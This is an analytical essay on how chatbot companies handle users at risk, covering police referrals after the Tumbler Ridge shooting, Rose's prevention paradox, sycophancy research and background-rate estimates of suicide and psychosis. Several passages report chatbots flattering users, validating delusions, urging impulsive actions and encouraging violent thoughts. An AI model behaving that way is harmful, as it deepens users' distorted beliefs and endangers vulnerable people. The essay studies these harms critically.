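The best-known decision not to call the police concerned violence against others. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Canada. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided the case did not meet their "higher threshold" for a referral. OpenAI banned the account without telling the police. The Next Web credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the internal debate.

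In February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then killed herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account only after her name became public. Its system to stop banned users from returning had failed to detect her.

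Later that month, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. OpenAI had not referred the account to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" in it. Since then, the company had brought in mental health and behavioral experts to help with difficult cases. It had also relaxed its criteria for referral, because a dangerous user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under the new protocol.

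O'Leary dated the work with experts to "several months ago", so at least part of the change probably came before the shooting. O'Leary did not say in the letter whether OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had banned earlier. Rechecking those accounts could have identified this account in time. O'Leary promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of users who return after a ban and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

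The classifier and the first reviewers had worked in this case. If there was a failure, it was in the final decision, which a more sensitive classifier would not have changed.

### Would a lower threshold have been better?

This case alone can't show whether OpenAI should have called the police. A rule requiring a referral here would also have required one for every account that looked equally worrying in June 2025, and the public knows about this account only because of what its owner did later. The employees who recommended a referral made that judgment without hindsight, so it deserves to be taken seriously. To evaluate it fairly, we would need to know how many other accounts employees had wanted to refer and what happened to the people behind them.

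Suppose there are N equally worrying accounts for each user who goes on to commit a mass killing. Referring all of them is worthwhile if

N × cost of a mistaken referral < chance that police prevent the killing × harm of the killing

If the police would prevent one in five of these attacks, and an attack is 100,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral, the rule is worthwhile as long as N is below 20,000. If mistaken referrals often lead to frightening armed visits or wrongful arrests, an attack might be only 5,000 times as bad, and the limit falls to 1,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that referrals can be justified even when nearly all of them concern people who would never have killed anyone, and that the decision depends heavily on the number of similar accounts.

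It is also uncertain whether the police could have prevented the attack. It took place about eight months after OpenAI banned the account, so police who visited in June 2025 might have found no definite plan. Whether they could have done anything useful would have depended on what they already knew about her, whether she had access to guns and what the law allowed.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI published the first rough figure for the number of referrals to law enforcement. The company made more than 200 between July and September, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). That is a little over two a day, from a product with more than a billion weekly users.

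If OpenAI's staff apply the new criteria as O'Leary described, those 800 should include the accounts they detect that are as worrying as Van Rootselaar's. If one of the 800 users would otherwise commit a mass killing each year, N would be no more than 800, which is below both of the limits above. The calculation leaves out other violence that referrals may prevent, such as attacks on family members.

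This is a reasonable argument for the lower threshold, and it weakens the objection that such a rule would send the police too many reports. It isn't conclusive, because the rate of one in 800 is only an assumption. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 200 referrals resulted from the new criteria.

### What happened after referrals

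OpenAI said in its post that referrals "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Police accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

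The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order not to approach his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. Diniz (2026) reports in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* that specialists have questioned the limits of such evidence and stressed the need to examine whole conversations. The replies could matter a great deal, for example if they showed that he and ChatGPT were writing a story or that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

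The dates also suggest that this case was not one of the 200. If the man spent 54 days in custody before August 13, the police arrested him around June 20, before the third quarter began.

Anthropic has made at least one referral that led to an arrest. According to the arrest report described by Constantin, a woman in Florida told Claude on September 26 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, human reviewers examined them and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The sheriff said she later told them she used AI like a "diary". She faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

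The Florida law makes it a crime to threaten a mass shooting in writing. A conviction would establish that she made a threat, but not that she would have carried it out. If companies counted arrests or convictions as correct predictions of violence, they would exaggerate the accuracy of their referrals. When police visit someone and no attack follows, the outcome is just as hard to interpret, because the police may have prevented an attack or the person may never have intended one.

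### What companies have not published

Rijo notes that OpenAI's post did not give the countries involved, the kinds of threats or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. The post also did not estimate how many referrals concerned people who posed no danger, or how many dangerous users the company missed. Without these figures, nobody can calculate the precision or sensitivity of the process.

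OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content, 28 emergency requests and 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. For the previous six months, OpenAI also reported how often it had disclosed data in response to government requests and how many accounts were affected. The page has no similar table for the police referrals that OpenAI starts itself, and no count of notices to parents or trusted contacts.

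Some of this may change in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering July to December 2026. The company has promised "relevant data", anonymized examples and an account of how well its safeguards work, with updates every six months, but it has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that violence safeguards require solving "novel problems in recognizing risk", which is a good reason to publish errors as well as successes.

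Measuring the errors would take work, but a company could do much of it. It could ask police departments what they found after each referral. To look for missed cases, it could check whether people charged with serious violence had accounts, and whether its systems had flagged those accounts or its reviewers had seen them. OpenAI found Van Rootselaar's second account in a similar way. This method would miss anyone who used a false name or whose crime never became known.

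### Privacy and deterrence

Human review means that reviewers read the private conversations of many people who have done nothing wrong. More careful review can make this worse, because a reviewer who wants to know whether a violent passage is fiction may have to read weeks of the user's other conversations. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information and makes them work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but a person who thought of the chatbot as a diary may object to anyone reading their conversations.

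Critics also worry that monitoring will expand. Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* acknowledges that governments and companies have a history of using child safety to justify weaker privacy, but questions whether safety and privacy must always conflict. Trusted Contact supports that view because it alerts someone with the user's consent and doesn't share the conversation. The same approach would work poorly for threats against others, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to agree to a warning.

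The practical objection to police referrals is that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they fear the police. After the Florida arrest, the sheriff warned that users "are never truly anonymous". If fear silenced 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week, 12,000 a week would lose the chance of a helpline link. OpenAI's published criterion for police referrals covers harm to others, not suicide, but a frightened user may not know that. People who intend violence could move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company would see their plans.

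Defenders of referrals can point out that people still go to therapy, where confidentiality has similar limits. Since the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff* decision in 1976, many US states have required or allowed therapists to act when a patient seriously threatens someone. However, *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared states before and after they adopted such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have avoided treatment or hidden violent thoughts, and therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. The estimate comes from a single observational study, and other differences between states could explain part of it.

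Nobody knows whether chatbot users would react the same way. A company could compare how often users disclose suicidal or violent thoughts before and after a widely reported arrest, but a fall could also mean that fewer people had such thoughts or that they had moved to another product. Meanwhile, the company can reduce needless fear by explaining in plain language, before anyone is in a crisis, which conversations its staff may read and which they may report to the police.

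## Choosing between finding the few at high risk and changing the product for everyone

Alerts, reviews and police referrals reach only the people a classifier flags. A developer can also change the product for everyone, for example by making the chatbot less flattering, and so help people whom no classifier would find. Which approach prevents more harm depends largely on how much of the harm falls on people at high risk.

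### Rose's prevention paradox

In a 1985 paper, the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose compared two ways of preventing disease. The high-risk strategy is to find the people most likely to fall ill and treat them. The population strategy is to lower everyone's risk a little, for example by reducing air pollution. Rose argued that the population strategy can prevent more disease, because many people at small risk may produce more cases than a few people at high risk.

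One of Rose's examples was Down's syndrome. Mothers aged 40 or over were at least 18 times as likely as mothers under 30 to have an affected baby, but they had only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had 51%, because they had 78% of all babies.

The drawback of the population strategy is that a measure can do a lot of good for a population but very little for each person in it. Rose called this the prevention paradox. Most people who wear a seat belt would have been fine without one, so they have little reason to make the effort.

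The high-risk strategy offers more benefit to each person it targets, but poor prediction limits it. In a British study that Rose cited, men with both early signs of heart disease and other risk factors had a 22% chance of a heart attack within five years. They accounted for only 12% of the heart attacks, so even a perfect treatment for them would not have prevented the other 88%.

Rose also warned that researchers can overlook a cause that affects everyone. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic. Similarly, everyone who uses a chatbot is exposed to its default personality. A company that compares harmed users with other users of the same model may find that the harmed users were lonelier or more unwell and conclude that it needs a better classifier, even if the default personality contributed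 to every case. To measure the personality's effect, the company has to compare people using versions with different defaults.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users. One million of them each have a 1% risk of serious harm in a year, so about 10,000 of them would be harmed. The other 999 million each have a risk of only 0.002%, but there are so many of them that about 20,000 would be harmed.

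The developer could look for high-risk users with a classifier that has 60% sensitivity, and offer them help that works half the time. That would prevent 3,000 of the 10,000 harms expected among them (10,000 × 0.6 × 0.5). It could instead change the default so that everyone's risk falls by 15%, which would prevent about 4,500 harms. Two thirds of these would be among ordinary users, whose individual risk would fall only from 20 to 17 in a million.

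Write H for the number of harms among high-risk users and L for the number among everyone else. Targeting prevents more harm when

sensitivity × success rate × H > risk reduction × (H + L)

which rearranges to

H / (H + L) > risk reduction / (sensitivity × success rate)

In the example, the right side is 0.15/0.30, so targeting is better only if high-risk users suffer more than half of all the harm. They suffer a third, so changing the product for everyone is better. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

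| Change to the example | Harms targeting prevents | Harms the default change prevents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Sensitivity is 95% instead of 60% | 4,750 | 4,500 |
| The help works 80% of the time instead of 50% | 4,800 | 4,500 |
| The default change cuts risk by 5% instead of 15% | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Ordinary users' risk is 0.0005% instead of 0.002% | 3,000 | 2,250 |

Companies have not published the numbers needed to apply this condition to a real chatbot. Distorted beliefs are more common in conversations about personal topics, which suggests that risk is uneven, but many people in no particular danger also ask chatbots about their relationships.

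The comparison also leaves out costs. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary users, the developer has to offer help to about 1.6 million people, or 530 for each harm prevented. The default change affects 222,000 people for each harm prevented, so it is cheaper only if it costs less than about 1/400 as much per person as the targeted help.

A change for everyone can also cause harm. If this one led to a new serious harm in five users per million, it would cause 5,000 harms and prevent 4,500. Rose described a trial of a cholesterol-lowering drug that seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected about one person in 1,000 each year. Rose therefore asked for stronger evidence of safety when a measure adds something new, such as a drug, than when it removes an unnatural exposure, such as smoking. By that standard, reducing flattery needs less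 evidence of safety than adding break reminders or session limits.

A developer can use both strategies. If the default change came first and the targeted help still worked as well afterward, together they would prevent about 7,000 harms. Rose thought competition between the strategies was usually unnecessary, but that removing the underlying causes should have priority.

### Less flattery by default

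The best evidence that a chatbot's default behavior can affect ordinary users concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose posts where other forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models told the poster they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

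Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to repair the relationship, than people who had talked to the other one. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes toward AI hardly changed the results, so the researchers concluded that anyone can be susceptible.

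This is good evidence that one kind of harm is widespread, and changing the default works best against widespread harms. It is much weaker evidence about severe harm, because the researchers deliberately used fairly low-stakes conflicts and measured intentions after a single conversation, and being slightly less willing to apologize is much less serious than having a psychotic episode.

The participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. If a company removes the flattery, users will therefore notice the loss immediately but find the benefit hard to see. A company that relies on user ratings may end up making its chatbot more sycophantic.

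OpenAI made this mistake in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

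Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Its other tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

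A small live comparison could not have ruled out a rise in rare, serious harm. In the worked example, the average risk is 30 in a million per year. Suppose an update raised it to 36 in a million, and a company spent a year comparing one million people who had the update with one million who didn't. It would expect 36 harms in the first group and 30 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 500 million users, the same increase would mean 3,000 more harms a year. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behavior problems even when the numbers look good, which is sensible because the numbers may not reveal the harm.

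The company published no estimate of how much harm the update caused or the rollback prevented. The episode is strong evidence that a default change can reach hundreds of millions of people within days, but it provides no estimate of the figure set at 15% in the example.

### The cost to attached users

Rose's argument is simplest when a measure burdens everyone about equally, but making a chatbot less warm burdens some users far more than others. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes a Reddit post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot over more than a year of isolation and stress. After an update made it more distant, the user felt rejected and grieved for a "virtual companion", despite knowing that it wasn't human. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) similarly describes how model updates feel to users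 in an ongoing relationship with a chatbot, who experience them as a sudden break in it.

These accounts show that such distress occurs, but not how often. About 1.2 million users show signs of heightened attachment each week, which gives a rough idea of how many people could be affected. A company that uses the population strategy therefore still needs to take some care with high-risk users. It could announce a change in advance, make it gradually and check the effect on its heaviest users separately, because an average over all users would hide their reaction.

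After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" and promised a choice of personalities. A choice helps people who dislike the new default, but those most at risk may be the most likely to switch back. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, people who considered themselves dependent on AI chatbots reported that validation of their thoughts and feelings somewhat increased their use, while others reported something closer to no effect. If every high-risk user in the worked example returned to the old personality and nobody else did, changing the default would prevent only about 3,000 harms, no more than targeting would.

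### Better replies to people in distress

Some changes apply to everyone but make a difference only when they are needed. OpenAI's October 2025 update, for example, improved ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, but someone asking for a recipe would have had little reason to notice it. Such changes reach as many people as the population strategy, with as little disruption as helping only a few, and the company doesn't have to identify users to a reviewer or a relative.

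Reducing bad replies reduces serious harm by a smaller percentage, because bad replies contribute to only some of that harm. OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in bad replies in conversations about suicide. Suppose the same reduction applied to all bad replies, and that bad replies contributed to a quarter of all serious harms. If those harms fell in proportion to the replies, the change would prevent about 16% of all serious harms.

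The model still has to detect who needs a different reply. Transluce, an AI research organization, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes respond poorly to creative writing and role-play about suicide. OpenAI and Anthropic provided information about how real people use their chatbots for support, which made the simulations more realistic. The simulations can show that replies have improved, but not how many people this has helped.

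### Break reminders, session limits and age-based settings

OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025 (MacRumors, *OpenAI Adds Break Reminders and Mental Health Features to ChatGPT*, 2025) and later made them more frequent for teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT. In nearly half of teenagers' conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, according to OpenAI figures reported by Geo News.

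That figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show that the reminders work. Some of these conversations would have ended within five minutes anyway. If they had an average of eight minutes left and were equally likely to end at any moment, 46% would have ended in that time without a reminder. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding reminders from a random sample of long conversations and comparing the results. It would also need to check whether people came back an hour later and whether they felt better.

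A hard limit on session length would be more forceful, but the evidence for it is also indirect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which signs of emotional dependence were associated with heavy use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which followed users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being. In both cases, people may have used chatbots more because they were already struggling, and a limit would not resolve those struggles.

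Session length may also be the wrong thing to limit. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* suggests that how often people use chatbots, and how their use changes over time, are better signs of dependence. A two-hour session limit would interrupt a programmer who works with a chatbot all afternoon, but it wouldn't affect someone who turns to it briefly for comfort forty times a day.

A limit could even hurt the people it is supposed to protect. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, described having a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. Outages didn't necessarily distress every user, according to the study. But cutting someone off in the middle of a crisis is obviously dangerous, so a company should at least exempt those conversations and test the limit on a small group first.

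Age-based settings fall between the two strategies, because they apply to everyone in a group with a higher average risk. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically applies stronger protections if a user gives an age from 13 to 17 or its system estimates that the user is under 18. Applying these protections requires detecting a user's age instead of a crisis. If a chatbot had a billion adult users and its system mistook 5% of them for teenagers, 50 million adults would get a more restricted product. Teenagers it mistook for adults would get no extra protection.

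The settings also have to work. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT for Teens reliably refused explicit sexual role-play, but other protections failed and some got worse after the launch. OpenAI disputes the tests of parental alerts, and told Reuters that many of them may have finished before the controls were fully active. The institute worries that parents will have false confidence in the protections. A protection that doesn't work can increase the risk if parents supervise their children less because of it.

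### "Extremely rare" and "over a million people a week"

OpenAI describes conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare" and gives only percentages. Critics instead say that more than a million people a week have them. Both descriptions are accurate, but they make different responses seem natural.

The percentage is the right number for predicting a classifier's precision or comparing two products of different sizes. An ordinary user can also see from it that most people's conversations are nothing like this. But 0.15% alone doesn't show how much help is needed. A helpline preparing for referrals from ChatGPT needs to know whether to expect a hundred callers or a hundred thousand.

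The count shows the size of the need and that even a small improvement could help many people. But it leaves out how many users are fine, and it can rise simply because more people use the product. Readers can also mistake it for a count of victims.

People react differently to a risk stated as a percentage than to the same risk stated as a number of people. In a study published in 2000, Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked clinicians whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. When told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% of the clinicians refused, compared with 41% when told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would be violent. One explanation is that "20 out of 100" makes people picture actual violent patients.

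A large count can even make a risk seem greater when the rate is lower. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when they read that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, nearly twice the rate.

These experiments used risks much higher than 0.15% and always stated the total number of people, which headlines about a million users often omit. The difference in how readers respond to "extremely rare" and "over a million" is probably larger than the experiments found. A company or journalist can reduce the problem by giving the rate, the count and the total together, as in "about 15 in every 10,000 weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million".

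### Is it acceptable to spread small risks for a wide benefit?

Suppose a company knows that a flattering default causes the 4,500 extra harms in the worked example, and that all billion users enjoy it slightly more than the alternative. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh those harms against the small gain in enjoyment.

On an aggregative view, the company should add up the benefits and harms to everyone. It should remove the flattery if a serious harm is more than about 222,000 times as bad as one user losing the slight extra enjoyment, and keep it if the ratio is lower. This view makes the decision depend on quantities that a company can try to measure, but it allows enough trivial pleasures to outweigh ruined lives.

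Many people find it unacceptable to let small benefits to many users outweigh severe harm to a few. This objection makes sense if we compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped and in pain at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuers can free the technician only by interrupting the broadcast. Scanlon argues that they should, however many people are watching, because no single viewer has a complaint nearly as serious as the technician's. By the same reasoning, users' enjoyment of flattery can't outweigh another user's breakdown, however many users enjoy it.

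This view is hard to apply because nobody knows in advance which users will be harmed. Some of its defenders compare complaints after the outcome, when 4,500 people have been badly hurt and everyone else has lost only some enjoyment. That clearly rules out the flattery, but it also seems to rule out many ordinary activities, such as driving to a concert, because someone will eventually die on the way. Others compare the risks people face beforehand. An ordinary user's extra risk is three in a million, which many people would accept for a product they like. This version can therefore permit a large and predictable number of deaths, as long as each person's risk is small enough.

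High-risk users, by contrast, face an extra risk of 0.15% in the example, or about one in 670, which gives them a serious complaint against flattery that makes the chatbot only slightly more pleasant. Comparing risks beforehand therefore gives the company a strong reason to remove the flattery or protect these users in some other way, even if the total enjoyment is very large.

In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, the philosopher Stephen John argues that we have separate moral reasons to help the people at greatest risk and to do the most good overall, and that these sometimes conflict. He describes an epidemiologist who gave a talk praising population strategies, then complained that a friend had been fined for driving just over 80 on the motorway when the police could have gone after reckless young drivers. The reasoning in the talk supported the fine, because many slightly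 fast drivers may cause more deaths than a few very fast ones.

John also asks what one person's calculated risk measures. In the worked example, a user's risk is 1% if the company knows about an earlier crisis, but about 0.003% if the company knows nothing about the user and uses the average for all users. If a company could rely on the average, it could make every complaint look trivial by choosing not to find out who was in danger. It should instead consider the risk to the most vulnerable group it could reasonably identify, even if it decides that changing the default would prevent more harm than flagging people in that group one by one.

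## Telling harm the chatbot caused from harm that would have happened anyway

A company can't tell how much harm a safer default would prevent unless it knows how much harm the chatbot causes now. Any product with more than a billion users will have many who die by suicide or develop psychosis, even if it has no effect on either. Attributable harm is the harm that would not have happened without the chatbot. To measure it, researchers have to estimate how much harm would have happened anyway.

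### Observed and expected cases

After a mass vaccination, some people fall ill by coincidence. Vaccine safety researchers therefore compare the number of cases they observe with the number they would expect if the vaccine had no effect. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, describe how manufacturers did this for Covid-19 vaccines:

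expected cases = number of people exposed × risk window × background rate

The risk window is the time after exposure in which harm is likely to appear. The background rate is how often the illness occurs in similar people without the exposure.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2013) estimate in *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* that if 10 million people in China were vaccinated, about 7.7 would develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks even if the vaccine played no part. This is based on a background rate of 0.67 per 100,000 people a year. In the UK, the expected number would be 21.5, so 20 cases in the six weeks after a campaign of this size would be alarming in China but normal in the UK.

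An error in the background rate looks like an effect of the product. If 100 cases would occur without a vaccine but researchers expect 80, a harmless vaccine will seem to increase cases by 25%. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested comparisons with background rates on past vaccination data, using outcomes that vaccines don't cause and artificial harms that multiplied a rate by 1.5 to 4. In large databases, the method missed at most 20% of the artificial harms, but most analyses raised false alarms for 20% to 100% of the outcomes that vaccines don't cause. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the false alarms but didn't eliminate them.

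### Expected suicides among chatbot users

The latest global estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) are for 2021. IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives a total of 727,000 suicides and a rate of 8.9 per 100,000, adjusted for differences in age between populations. (IASP is the International Association for Suicide Prevention.) For a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, the expected number in a year is

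1.2 billion × 1 year × 8.9 per 100,000 ≈ 107,000

That is about 2,050 a week even if the product has no effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar estimate in an interview covered by Fortune (2025). He reasoned that if 10% of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide each week use ChatGPT, about 1,500 of them may have talked to it first. This is an estimate of background deaths, not of deaths that ChatGPT caused.

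The world average is only a starting point, because chatbot users differ from the world's population. The table uses regional rates from UN News (2025) to show how much the expected number depends on where users live.

| Assumption about the 1.2 billion users | Suicides per 100,000 a year | Expected a year | Expected a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the world average | 8.9 | 107,000 | 2,050 |
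| No children under 13 | 11.7 | 140,000 | 2,700 |
| All at the Eastern Mediterranean rate | 4.0 | 48,000 | 920 |
| All at the European rate | 10.1 | 121,000 | 2,320 |
| All at the African rate | 11.5 | 138,000 | 2,650 |

The second row divides the 727,000 deaths by the roughly 6.2 billion people aged 13 and over, since young children rarely die by suicide and rarely have accounts. The expected number of suicides also depends on the share of users who are male, because men die by suicide at more than twice the rate of women. If the rate were exactly twice as high, a group of users that is 60% male would have about 7% more suicides than one that is half male.

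Mental health is harder to adjust for. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for mental health support. If distressed people are more likely to use chatbots, users will have a higher suicide rate than other people of the same age, sex and country even if the chatbot has no effect. Suicidal thoughts are also common among young adults. In 2024, 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide, according to National Alliance on Mental Illness figures cited in Platformer.

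The death records also have gaps. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, about 61% of the world's suicides occur in countries where registration data are so poor that WHO has to rely on statistical models. Officials often record suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent.

### How large an increase could go unseen

If researchers knew the background rate exactly and had a record of every user's death, they could detect a very small increase. The standard deviation of such a count is roughly its square root, so 95% of the time a year's total would fall within about 640, or 0.6%, of the expected 107,000.

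In practice, the uncertainty about how many suicides would have happened anyway is far larger. If that estimate were still off by up to 10% after careful adjustment, the chatbot could cause almost 11,000 more suicides a year, or about 200 a week, and the total would still look normal. An error of 5% could hide more than 5,000 a year.

National and global suicide totals can't reveal an effect of this size either. WHO's estimate of global suicides rose by 24,000 between 2019 and 2021, while the rate fell slightly. Both years came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the estimates are useful as background but can't show any effect chatbots have had since.

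A list of 2,000 ChatGPT users who died in one week would not show that ChatGPT caused any of the deaths, because about that many would be expected anyway. Futurism reports that lawsuits against OpenAI link ChatGPT to at least eight deaths. A company can't dismiss those eight by pointing to the 2,000, because when that many deaths are expected every week, thousands that the chatbot did cause could go unnoticed.

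An increase is easier to see in a group at higher risk. Suppose two million users each have a 0.2% chance of suicide in a year, which means 4,000 deaths, and the chatbot doubles their risk. The extra 4,000 deaths would raise the total for all users by less than 4% but would double the count within the group.

### New cases of psychosis

For psychosis, the background rate is less certain. In a 2019 review of international studies, Hannah Jongsma and colleagues estimated that 26.6 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year, with a 95% interval from 22.0 to 31.7. Among 1.2 billion users, that would be about 319,000 new cases a year, or 6,100 a week, with an interval from 264,000 to 380,000 a year. An increase of almost 20%, or about 60,000 cases a year, could therefore go undetected even before any adjustment for who uses chatbots. Most of the studies came from wealthy countries.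 Psychosis also often begins in early adulthood, so a younger group of users would have more new cases.

These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI's percentage includes people who were already ill, while the 6,100 a week are people falling ill for the first time.

John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of patients with "AI psychosis" after reading about it in the news, but he told Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that it never came. This is evidence against a very large increase among the patients he sees. But a clinic that normally has 50 new cases of psychosis a year could have anywhere from about 36 to 64 by chance alone, so its staff would notice if the number doubled, but not if it rose by 10%.

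Counting only psychosis that involves a chatbot would reduce the background, provided that the expected number used the same definition. Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers had trouble matching definitions in this way. A regulator asked one of them to include conditions such as sepsis when it counted cases of multisystem inflammatory syndrome, a rare reaction to infection. Serradell and colleagues put the background rate of the syndrome at 0.5 to 2 per 100,000 children a year and that of sepsis at 300 to 600 per 100,000 adults, and they call the resulting analysis uninterpretable. Delusions about chatbots have no background rate from before chatbots existed, so researchers can only ask whether the same people would have developed delusions about something else.

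### Case reports, survey responses and chat logs

A case report can describe one person's illness in detail, including possible causes other than the chatbot. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged the belief, but she was also taking prescription stimulants and had slept very little. She recovered in hospital and fell ill again after she stopped her antipsychotic medicine, resumed the stimulants and kept using chatbots. Because these happened together, we can't tell which of them contributed to the relapse.

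*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, argues that such reports can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that they cause or worsen psychosis.

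The largest set of accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots harmed them or someone close to them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 responses to the group's online form, 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians identified delusions in 102 responses, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. Four responses described a suicide. The clinicians at first agreed only moderately on whether delusions were present, and less on whether the person had a new mental illness.

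The number 185 can't be compared with an expected count, because nobody knows how many people had similar experiences and never found the form. The form also attracted people who already blamed a chatbot. The responses are more useful for showing what to look for, such as delusions of grandeur, which were 1.7 times as common as delusions of persecution. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this difference might reflect flattery by chatbots. They describe their work as a preliminary search for safety signals, not evidence of causation.

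Most of the dated cases began between April and September 2025. OpenAI released an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April, but it lasted only a few days, so it can't explain six months of cases by itself. Growing use is another possible explanation. People may also have been more likely to report recent troubles than older ones, because the form opened in August 2025.

Chat logs are stronger evidence about what happened because they don't depend on anyone's memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from 19 people. Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots'. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

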